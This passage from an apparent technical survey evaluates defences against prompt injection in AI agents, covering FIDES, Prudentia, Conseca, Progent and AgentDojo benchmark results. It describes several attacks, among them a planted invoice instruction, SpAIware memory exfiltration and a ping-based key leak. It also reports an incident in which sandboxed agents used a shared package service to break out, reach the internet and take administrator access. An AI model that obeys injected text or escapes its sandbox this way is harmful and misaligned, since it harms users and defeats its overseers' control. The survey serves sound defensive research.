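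An answer with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among three carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$. A string has no fixed limit. Even twenty lower-case letters can carry $20 \log_2 26 \approx 94$ bits, and an injected instruction needs more than twenty letters to convey much.

Small answers add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers have

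$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible combinations, which is why about twenty guesses were enough to find the PIN. Similarly, an attacker who controlled the answers to twenty of the planner's questions could choose among more than a million paths through the task, if each answer led the planner to do something different.

The join of two bool labels is bool, so under the type order a context with twenty untrusted answers has the same type as a context with one. A developer who wants to limit the total has to count the answers separately. Costa and colleagues say it would be straightforward to keep a labelled history and check policies against it, which would make such a count possible. They left typed answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so the tests don't show how well typed answers work in practice.

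### One bit that approves a payment

A single bit can't carry an instruction to send the budget file to a stranger, so a typed answer prevents the attacker from giving the planner a new goal. But it doesn't limit the damage from an action the user has already made conditional on the answer.

Suppose a user tells her agent to pay a caterer's invoice if it matches the price in an earlier email. The planner has the quarantined model compare the two and return true or false. A dishonest caterer sends an invoice for €40,000 instead of €4,000 and adds an instruction for any AI system to report that the prices match. If the model follows that instruction, the user overpays by €36,000, even though the model returned only one bit.

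If $L(a_i)$ is the loss from answer $a_i$, an attacker who controls the answer can cause a loss of

$$\max_i L(a_i).$$

The number of bits limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose among, but not how bad the worst outcome is. A choice among 1,000 background colours for a slide carries almost ten bits but is harmless.

Costa and colleagues show a smaller case of this in a sample run. A user asks the agent to look up reviews of a Paris hotel and book a room if the rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews, the planner opens an answer containing only the word "true", and the agent books the room. A hotel owner who planted an injection in a review could produce the same answer. The policy in their tests would block the booking because it requires a trusted context for reservations, but a policy that accepted untrusted yes-or-no answers would allow it.

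In OpenSSH, one bit also determines whether someone may log in, but the privileged monitor computes that bit itself. A developer could treat the invoice similarly, using ordinary code to compare the amount with an agreed price in a record the caterer can't edit. Without such a record, a typed answer is safe only if the user could tolerate every possible value. For the meeting request, a wrong answer might at worst create an unwanted calendar entry, provided the policy also limits the participants.

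### Asking the user

When neither a typed answer nor a check by ordinary code is enough, the system can ask the user for approval. That approval is an endorsement, and Narisetty and colleagues describe endorsement from a trusted channel as the only sanctioned way to raise the integrity of data. The approval therefore has to reach the monitor by a route that outsiders can't write to, which rules out an email claiming that the user has already agreed.

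The user also needs enough information to decide. Before approving the caterer's invoice, she needs to see the amount, the account number, the source of each, and preferably something independent to compare them with, such as last month's invoice. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing where data came from and its trust level. They also warn that attackers may try to manipulate what the prompt displays. For instance, if the prompt includes the quarantined model's summary of the invoice, the caterer may have influenced the summary's wording.

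Kolluri and colleagues distinguish between approving a tool call and endorsing data. Their example is an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential call. If the planner opens the email, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If she endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can complete all ten items after one interruption.

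Endorsement saves the user time but requires more judgement. An approval prompt shows her a specific action, whereas to endorse text she has to predict what the agent will do after reading it. She also needs to see everything the planner will read, including any hidden comment like the one in Quarkslab's test. If she misses a malicious item, she doesn't get another chance to stop it. But approval prompts can also fail, because someone who has just approved nine harmless calls may not read the tenth carefully.

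Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that lets users endorse data but not declassify it in advance. Whether private information should be shared depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to have the agent ask the user about each tool call that would share it.

### Counting and reducing interruptions

Many current agents ask for approval far more often than this. In the Visual Studio Code editor, GitHub's Copilot Chat runs read-only tools without approval but requires it for all others. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of defences should count these requests, because labels can show that many of them are unnecessary.

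Let $v_i$ be the number of times an agent has to ask the user during task $i$. The paper's measure of interruptions adds up $v_i$ over the tasks the agent completes. A second measure is the share of all $n$ tasks that it completes with at most $k$ interruptions each:

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\left|\{i : \text{the agent completes task } i \text{ and } v_i \leq k\}\right|.$$

If an agent attempts four tasks and completes three of them with 0, 1 and 3 interruptions respectively, it has four interruptions in total. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its TCR@3 is 75%.

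Prudentia builds on FIDES and keeps its label checks, but it shows the model the labels and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the model must write a plan explaining why it needs the contents and which calls will follow. If it expects more than one consequential call, it asks the user to endorse the data. Otherwise it opens the data without asking and requests approval for the one call if necessary.

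The researchers compared Prudentia with FIDES and with an ordinary agent that asks about every consequential call. The table gives average results on AgentDojo over five runs.

| Model | Agent | Completed without interruption (TCR@0) | Completed with any number of interruptions | Total interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
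| | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Ordinary | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Ordinary | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Labels help even without a new planner. Adding label checks to the ordinary agent with o3-mini reduced interruptions from 48.2 to 32.4 without changing the number of tasks it completed. Prudentia's planning helps most with GPT-5. With GPT-4o, Prudentia interrupted the user more often than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. It also cost more, at 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task depending on the type of task, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

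The totals leave out failed tasks, so they understate how often a real user would be interrupted. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting calls that broke the policy. The researchers expect that a person would soon notice and stop it. An agent that completes fewer tasks also gets a lower total, which may partly explain FIDES's low figure with GPT-4o.

No people took part in these tests; the researchers assumed that users would approve every legitimate call and stop every call that came from an injection. They cite earlier research on people who stop reading security warnings, but their experiments can't show whether someone who sees seven prompts judges them better than someone who sees fifty.

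On WASP, a set of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia blocked every attack without any interruptions. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The tasks were easy for Prudentia because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, which the planner could do without reading what other people had written.

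A task can run without interruptions and still be unsafe. In one sample run, a user asks Prudentia to summarise her appointments and find a link for resetting her TechServices password. The agent opens the appointment descriptions without asking for endorsement, since it plans no consequential calls. It finds two emails about the password, one from techservices.com and one from an AOL address, and gives her the link from the first. An injection in an appointment description could have led it to give her the other, fraudulent link, and she would have received no warning because the policy doesn't treat a reply to the user as a consequential action.

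## Who sets the policy and which sources are trusted

Prudentia could have passed on a fraudulent password link because its policy doesn't treat a reply to the user as a consequential action. For every mechanism described so far, someone has to set a policy in advance. For those that use labels, someone also has to decide which sources to trust. If either decision is wrong, the check can work as designed and still let an attack through.

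### Where policies came from before agents

The Air Force already had clearances for its staff and classifications for its files, so Anderson's monitor had a policy to enforce. On phones, the policy comes from software developers. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, Android's developers define a list of permissions, an app's developer chooses from it, and the user sees the choice when installing the app. The app's code is fixed, so an analyst can also check whether the app needs each permission.

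An agent works from a task written as a sentence, without an app developer or fixed code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies two conditions for provable enforcement that such a sentence doesn't meet. The policy must be written in a formal language with a precise meaning, and it usually covers a known set of actions, such as the calls a program can make to its operating system. The meaning of "Don't share anything sensitive" depends on what counts as sensitive, and an agent's actions can't all be listed in advance because it can visit any web address and combine its tools in new ways.

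An administrator could write one policy for all tasks, but it would have to permit everything any task might need. Conseca and Progent instead have a language model translate each request into rules, which ordinary code then enforces.

### Conseca's policy for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a framework they developed at Google. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy, while the planner can still read everything:

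1. The policy model receives the user's request, the tool documentation, some example policies, and any context that the developer has chosen to trust.
2. For each tool, it writes whether the agent may use it, what the inputs must look like, and a reason in ordinary language.
3. The planner proposes actions, and ordinary code compares each one with the policy.
4. If the code refuses an action, the planner receives the reason and can try something else.

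In one example, Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy allows the agent to send email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent". The policy also forbids deleting email, which the task doesn't require. An injected instruction to send a file to an outside address would normally fail, but an instruction to send it to the wrong colleague could succeed.

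The written reasons are meant to let people audit the rules, but they can also hide mistakes. In this example, according to the reason, the recipient must be on a list of work users, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. As printed, the rule also searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so eve@work.com.example.org would pass. A user who approved the policy after reading only the reason would miss both problems.

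The developer also has to decide what the policy model may read. If the model can see the addresses of the user's team, it can limit email to the team instead of the whole company. But an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. Conseca's prototype also trusts the names of files and folders, and a saved attachment may keep the name that an outsider gave it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the prototype on 20 made-up office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the agent completed 14 tasks without a policy and 12 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion and none under one that forbade all changes. They also planted an email with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

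Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca's policy model can't always work out which permissions a task needs. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the policy model has to guess, because it isn't allowed to read the email. A broad guess gives an outsider's email the same permissions as the manager's. Conseca also checks actions one at a time, so it can't distinguish sending one email from flooding an inbox.

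### Progent's changing policies

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list tells the agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of Progent's rules for this task is:

`allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"`

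When the agent requests a tool call, ordinary code finds the rules for that tool and tests the "forbid" rules first. If one matches, the code blocks the call. Otherwise it looks for a matching "allow" rule and blocks the call if there isn't one. The agent normally receives an explanation and can continue with the task.

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It can then propose changes after the agent reads something new:

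| What the agent has read | Change to the policy | Effect on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for the to-do email | Initial policy |
| The to-do list | Also allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack | Expands them |
| The user's Slack name, "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrows them |
| An injected instruction to forward the inbox | Allow sending email, if the injection fools the model | Expands them |

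Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied. For each tool, let $\Phi_P(v)$ mean that no "forbid" rule in $P$ matches the inputs $v$ and at least one "allow" rule does. The solver then checks that

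$$\forall v:\ \Phi_{P'}(v) \Rightarrow \Phi_P(v).$$

Restricting Slack messages to "alice" passes, because the earlier policy allowed messages to anyone. Adding the email tool fails, so it needs approval from a person or an automatic rule, whichever the developer has put in charge of expansions. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker controls what the policy model writes. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

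The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. In the example, the to-do list and the injected instruction are both emails that lead to a request for more tools. Refusing all expansions stops the attack but prevents the agent from completing the to-do list. Approving them all makes the guarantee worthless. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to represent a careless user. Those results therefore depend on how well the policy model resisted the injections, not on the solver's guarantee.

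*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile tool results may cause the update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver addresses this criticism if somebody reviews the expansions carefully, but it helps less against a harmful narrowing. Suppose the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and a hostile document gives the attacker's account as the user's Slack name. The policy model might then restrict messages to that account. The solver would accept the change because it adds no permissions, but the agent could no longer send the summary to the right person.

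### A model in the trusted computing base

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to having a model write the policy at all. The argument has four steps:

1. A monitor enforces whatever its policy allows, so the policy is part of the trusted computing base.
2. Security engineers can in principle verify a classical component of that base against a precise specification.
3. No specification lists which actions an agent should be allowed to take after every possible history, so nobody can prove that a model will write the right policy.
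4. The trusted computing base has therefore become probabilistic, even if the code that enforces the policy is perfect.

A policy is correct only if it agrees with the user's request on every decision the agent might face. No program can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous. A second model could compare the policy with the request, but its answer would be probabilistic too.

The best defense of Conseca is that an attacker who can't influence the policy model's input can't cause a mistake in its output. But the attacker can still look for mistakes, for example by running the same model on common requests and noting which ones produce loose policies.

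Another reply is that the model writes the policy once, or updates it occasionally, instead of judging each call. A written policy stays the same until somebody changes it, and people can read it, test it and compare it with earlier versions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts these as advantages of explicit policies. These advantages matter much less if a system writes a new policy for every task and nobody reads it.

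Designers can also limit the harm a bad policy can do when a model writes it. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each write fixed rules that apply to every task. If a fixed rule forbids a call, the model's policy can't allow it. A company could forbid payments above a certain amount, though it would still rely on the model's policy for smaller ones.

People write bad policies too. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it mistakenly let `ping`, which tests a connection to another computer, run without it. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the web address it gave to `ping`. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. A person's mistake in a fixed rule needs only one repair, but a model that writes a policy for each request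 may make a different mistake each time, so fixing one policy doesn't help with the others.

Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a probabilistic base. They recommend correcting the model's decisions with facts from outside the model. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant that has misunderstood a request. An agent could similarly check a recipient against the user's address book, as long as outsiders can't add entries to it.

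### Text that reaches the agent through a trusted source

Labels usually depend on where data came from. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a malicious email has low integrity because its sender is untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues consider this initial labeling the trusted computing base of the whole approach, and they found it under-specified in every system they surveyed.

Conseca, Progent and AgentSandbox all assume that the user's own message is safe. The Dual LLM design already had a problem with users who paste in a stranger's text, but with Conseca or Progent the pasted text also reaches the model that writes the policy. If the office worker copies the outsider's email into her request and asks for a summary, the email's instruction to send the budget file could lead the policy model to permit sending it. A chat window could reduce the risk by labelling pasted text as untrusted,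 though it would sometimes mislabel instructions that the user had written in another program.

A colleague might also forward the outsider's email to the worker. If the company trusts its employees' emails, the forwarded copy gets a trusted label. The tested version of FIDES would show it to the planner and keep treating the context as trusted. If the planner followed the outsider's instruction, sending him the budget file would count as a trusted action, so FIDES would allow it. The file's list of permitted readers wouldn't prevent this, because the email policy in those tests required only that the action be trusted or that the recipients be permitted to read the data. Requiring both would stop the theft, but would also stop the worker's agent from sending her manager a summary of an email addressed only to her.

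Verifying the sender doesn't solve this, since the colleague did send the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about signed documentation, where a signature proves where a document came from but not that it is correct or safe to follow. The paper allows signed documentation or code from a known maintainer to receive a less restrictive label, provided a policy authorises the exception.

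A shared document is harder to label because it can have many authors. If the document has a single integrity label, one outside contributor makes all of it untrusted, even by correcting a spelling mistake. Labelling each paragraph separately would be more precise, but someone has to decide where one author's text ends, and an outsider might change the meaning of a colleague's sentence by deleting a word. Web pages have a similar problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling text by the website it came from, which is too coarse for a trusted site where strangers can post comments.

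When an agent saves text to memory, the record of where the text came from can be lost. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app called SpAIware, a hostile website or document made the app save the attacker's instructions in its "Memories" feature, which holds information about the user for later conversations. The instructions made the app send the attacker everything the user discussed afterwards, hidden in the web address of an invisible image. By then the hostile page was no longer in the conversation, and its text looked like one of the user's own preferences. To prevent this, a system has to store the label with the memory and restore it when the agent reads the memory. Narisetty and colleagues avoid relying on stored labels by treating all saved memory as untrusted.

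### Missing labels and Microsoft's release of FIDES

Developers will sometimes forget to label a source. Unlabelled data should therefore default to the strictest value on each scale, untrusted and secret, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. If the default is trusted, a forgotten label can let an attacker's text control a payment.

FIDES now offers a practical test of this choice. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in version 1.3.0 and later of Agent Framework, Microsoft's software library for building agents. FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. According to Microsoft's documentation, it works only in Python, with a .NET version planned.

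The released version has three levels of confidentiality: public, private, and a stricter level for personal data and credentials. These levels are easier to use than the research version's lists of readers, but they can't distinguish a file for one manager from a file for the whole company. Developers label the data that each tool returns and set limits on the tools that act on it.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker posts a report telling the agent to read a file of secrets and publish it in a comment. The developer has labelled reports as untrusted and files as private, and has limited the comment tool to public data. The agent may follow the instruction and open the file, but FIDES then blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. The tool for changing files cannot run in an untrusted context unless a person overrides the block.

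Microsoft's own accounts of what happens to unlabelled data disagree:

- The release post says that FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, and asks developers whether a stricter default would be better.
- The documentation's table of settings gives untrusted and public as the default for a tool's results.
- Elsewhere, the documentation says that a tool without a label passes on the combined label of its inputs, and that a single unlabelled item of content counts as trusted and public.

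The difference matters even for a tool that just fetches web pages. If the user types the address, the input is trusted, so the rule about inputs would make the page trusted too, even though a stranger wrote it. The default in the table would make it untrusted. A developer should therefore label every tool explicitly. FIDES also has a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything, which can help find labels that are too strict.

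The untrusted, public default, which the documentation describes as secure, protects integrity but not confidentiality. Suppose a developer forgets to label a tool that reads personnel records. The comment tool in Microsoft's example refuses private data, but a record from the unlabelled tool would count as public, so the agent could publish it in a GitHub comment. A private default would prevent this. It would also block public comments whenever the agent had used any unlabelled tool, which might lead developers to switch the default back to public.

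### Stating what has to be true

Christodorescu and colleagues say that a security assumption must be something the attacker can't influence. Few claims about agents meet that standard. For example, "We trained the model never to send secrets to strangers" doesn't, because whether the model follows its training depends on its input, part of which the attacker may have written.

Tsai and Bagdasarian state that Conseca's design trusts the user's request, the context chosen by the developer, the policy model, the enforcement code, and the developer's work in connecting the agent to Conseca. If all of these are trustworthy, no tool action can violate the policy, though the policy may still not match what the user wanted. The list also gives a reviewer specific things to examine, such as whether outsiders can write any of the trusted context.

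A similar statement for a system with labels would have to add that each label reflects who can write to the source and that stored data keeps its label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the code that propagates them as part of the trusted computing base. It also requires that every action affecting protected resources pass through the monitor and that outside content never expand the agent's permissions on its own.

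An incident in July 2026 shows how such an assumption can fail. OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access and some of the models' safeguards turned off. The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages, which could make internet requests for the agents. The agents used it to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No outside attacker was directing them. A review of only the limits on direct connections would have missed the route they used, because those limits didn't cover what the package service could do for them.

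## What benchmark tests have measured

Researchers use benchmarks, most often AgentDojo, to measure how many attacks a defence stops and how much work an agent can still do under it. Several designs stop all or nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but their agents usually complete fewer tasks. The benchmark's standard attack doesn't adapt to the defence, and most of its tasks are simple, so a good score is fairly weak evidence that a design would work in practice.

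### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe four simulated settings, each with its own tools, data and tasks.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | Obtain a security code from the user's email |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
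| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Transfer as much money as possible to the attacker |

There are 97 user tasks in total. Each test case combines a user task with an attacker's goal from the same setting, which gives

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

cases. The software puts the attacker's text where an outsider could have written it, such as in an email or on a web page. The agent then works through the user's task, and its tool calls change the simulated mailbox or bank account.

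Ordinary code scores each run. For the user's task, it examines the agent's answer and compares the simulated data before and after the run. For the attacker's goal, it might check whether money has gone to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model to judge the runs, because an injection that fools the agent might fool that model too.

Researchers report how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, and in how many test cases it completes the user's task despite an attack. They also report the attack success rate. If $C$ is the set of test cases, and $g(c)$ is 1 when the attacker's goal is met in case $c$ and 0 otherwise, this rate is

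$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} g(c).$$

An agent that refuses to do anything gets a perfect score of zero, so the attack success rate means little without the completion figures.

In AgentDojo's original tests, the strongest version of its standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o with no defence. The attack succeeded most often in the Slack setting, at 92%, probably because attackers control much of what the tools there return. Tool filtering, in which the model picks its tools before it reads any untrusted data, cut the overall rate to 7.5%. Filtering works well partly because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs a tool that sends or changes something. In 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

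AgentDojo gives the agent one task at a time, so it doesn't measure how a hostile email that stays in the conversation affects later requests.

### What each part of FIDES contributes

FIDES hides untrusted data from the planner by storing it in variables, and checks labels before consequential tool calls. Costa and colleagues tested these parts separately and together on AgentDojo, running each version five times with GPT-4o. The completion figures below are unweighted averages of their results for the four settings without attacks.

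| Version | Successful attacks, as AgentDojo counts them | Successful attacks after manual correction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 160 | 152 | 84.3% |
| Hidden variables only | 12 | 0 | 46.5% |
| Label checks only | 20 | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES without label checks | 23 | 21 | 60.6% |
| Full FIDES | 3 | 0 | 50.0% |

Dividing these attack counts by 629 doesn't give a valid success rate, because the set of test cases has changed. Costa and colleagues used 36 attacker goals, nine more than the original benchmark had, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of test cases at over 900.

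With hidden variables only, the planner never reads untrusted text, so an injection can't change its plan, but it also can't read much of what it needs. By Costa and colleagues' own classification, an agent should be able to complete only about 21% of the tasks, averaged over the settings, without any model reading untrusted data. The rest of its 46.5% score came from lenient scoring, tasks where the right response was to stop, and lucky guesses. In one banking task, for example, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift. It couldn't read the payment descriptions, so it reported the amount of the only payment dated 1 January.

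With only label checks, the agent can read everything but then can't take many of the actions its task requires. Task completion in Slack fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. In travel, it was 73.0%, about the same as with no defence, because many of the tools there are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they don't leak private data.

FIDES also lets the planner open variables. Without label checks, this allowed 21 real attacks, since nothing stopped the planner from obeying a hostile email. The checks stopped those attacks but reduced completion from 60.6% to 50.0%. Overall, that is still eight points higher than with label checks alone. Completion was 28 points higher in Slack and 22 points higher in workspace, but 32 points lower in travel, where label checks alone had blocked little and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables.

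Injections also lowered the average task completion rate of an undefended agent from 84.3% to 72.0%, while the rate with full FIDES stayed at about 50%.

The labels in these tests were better than most developers could expect to have. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A developer who doesn't know where the attacks will come from might miss some of the untrusted fields.

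### Real and apparent attacks

Costa and colleagues examined the successful attacks by hand and removed those they considered harmless or wrongly scored. The removed cases were of several kinds:

- **Blocked calls:** one Slack test counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a tool call, even if the policy then blocks it.
- **Permitted actions:** one travel attack adds an event with no participants to the user's calendar. The policy allows this because it leaks nothing.
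- **Misleading text:** another travel attack makes the agent tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES doesn't try to prevent this, because the attack doesn't change the agent's plan or leak data.

Removing the blocked calls from the count is clearly right. Removing the misleading text is more debatable, since the user asked for travel advice and received an advertisement that an outsider had planted. The corrected count of zero means that no attack broke FIDES's policies, but some attacks still influenced what the user read. FIDES's designers made these decisions themselves, although they published both sets of counts.

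### The 6.3% figure

The introduction to the FIDES paper reports that hiding and revealing data reduces completed tasks by "only 6.3%" when the label checks are off. The introduction doesn't name the model, but the paper's tables show that the figure is for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and that the reduction was much larger with GPT-4o.

| Model | No defence | FIDES without label checks | Full FIDES |
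|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

Compared with no defence, full FIDES lowered task completion by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. With the checks off, it lowered completion by about 24 points with GPT-4o and 6 with o1, but these figures are less relevant because an agent with the checks off isn't secure.

The tables also conflict with the text's claim that the version with only hidden variables "performs well" with o1. Its average with o1 is 18.1%, compared with 46.5% with GPT-4o. This may be because o1 guessed less often and, as instructed, stopped when it couldn't read what it needed. Its average is close to the 21% that should be possible without reading untrusted data.

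Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair to FIDES, because the undefended agent gets its high score by taking consequential actions without permission. In their own tests, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent when neither could ask a person for help. Their argument is good where the alternative is asking the user about every action, but it is less relevant to someone who would otherwise let the agent act freely and accept the risk.

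Even with GPT-5, the most recent model in those tests (2025), FIDES working without help completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent with unlimited approvals. With GPT-4o, each task cost about 1.6 to 4.3 times as much under FIDES as with label checks only, depending on the setting.

### Progent and CaMeL

Narisetty and colleagues collected results that other research teams reported for their own systems. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. CaMeL, with OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attacks succeeded among those CaMeL was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended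 agent.

Benchmark results for these designs should not be used to rank them, because the test conditions differed. CaMeL lost seven points and FIDES lost 34, but the tests used different models and the CaMeL figures are for tasks under attack. Even the same model can give different results in different set-ups. With GPT-4o, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 39.9% of the time when Shi and colleagues tested Progent, compared with 47.7% in the original AgentDojo tests.

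*Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent's code with handwritten policies. No attacks succeeded, and under attack the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of workspace tasks. A competing system from the same paper did about as well. These results support Progent's enforcement code, but they don't test the model that normally writes and updates its policies, which is the part an attacker could most easily mislead.

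### Why a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence

Suppose a defence stops all 629 attacks in AgentDojo. If these were independent random samples of the attacks it would face, a standard approximation for the upper limit of the true success rate, at 95% confidence, would be

$$\frac{3}{629} \approx 0.5\%.$$

The 629 cases reuse the same 27 goals, usually with the same wording, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Real attackers can also study a defence and keep trying until something works, rather than choosing their attacks at random.

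When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, they warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and they intended other researchers to add new attacks to the benchmark. Most published scores for agent defences still come from fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published model-level defences, many of which had earlier been reported to stop almost all attacks.

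A defence that limits actions might do better, because an attacker who misleads the agent's model must still reach the goal through permitted actions or interfere with whatever sets the permissions. AgentDojo's standard attack isn't designed to do either, so a low success rate for that attack doesn't show how hard it would be to defeat the defence in these ways.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to each one, and found that fixed benchmarks often make defences look much stronger than they are. Some designs that limit an agent's actions, including Progent, still gave real protection. Attacks succeeded far less often when the user named the action than when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions it found in content such as an email. Users often delegate in this way, so a benchmark with mostly precise requests will tend to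 underestimate the risk.

The standard attack is also becoming less useful for comparing defences because newer models resist it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two 2026 models on 20 banking cases for each condition, and no attacks succeeded even without a defence. The paper's defence, a gateway that checks tool calls against a strict list, therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, and it lowered completion from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. However, in the tests with the gateway, the models still requested seven tool calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked them.

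### A small adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent themselves. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three settings with every attacker goal in the same setting. They tested AgentDojo's standard attack, then an adaptive one aimed at the model that updates the policy. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs.

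| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one overall, which may reflect the attack's weakness more than Progent's strength. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording they chose to mislead the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The adaptive attack did slightly better in banking, but only by one or two of 72 cases. The workspace results do not help compare the two attacks, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence.

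Shi and colleagues had already tried adaptive attacks on Progent with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues say that the earlier test found success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%, which agrees with their own results. Neither test shows what a stronger attacker could do. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try attacks that used only permitted actions, or attacks optimised with access to the model's internal workings. They tested one small model on 24 user tasks, and their paper has not passed peer review. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that has an interest in the result because it builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

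Progent's drawbacks were easier to measure. Under the standard attack, it reduced the share of test cases in which the agent completed the user's task from 45.2% to 27.1%. The rate stayed at 31.9% for banking tasks but fell from 47.5% to 20.8% for Slack tasks and from 56.3% to 28.5% for workspace tasks. Each task also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, because Progent kept updating its policy. A stronger model might write better policies and so cause a smaller drop in task completion.

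### Harder tasks

Most AgentDojo tasks suit defences that fix a plan in advance, so they don't test whether a defence lets the agent change its plan. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of the 97 tasks as requiring planning along the way. By Costa and colleagues' classification, about 20 have steps that depend on what the agent reads, so the two teams evidently used different criteria.

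AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions from third parties. A defence can therefore make an agent ignore every instruction outside the user's request, and the agent will still complete almost as many tasks. On a real shopping site, an agent that ignores a message telling it to log in before paying can't finish the purchase.

AgentDyn is designed to fill gaps in earlier benchmarks. It has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 test cases. Its tasks are longer than those in earlier benchmarks, and each requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds along the way.

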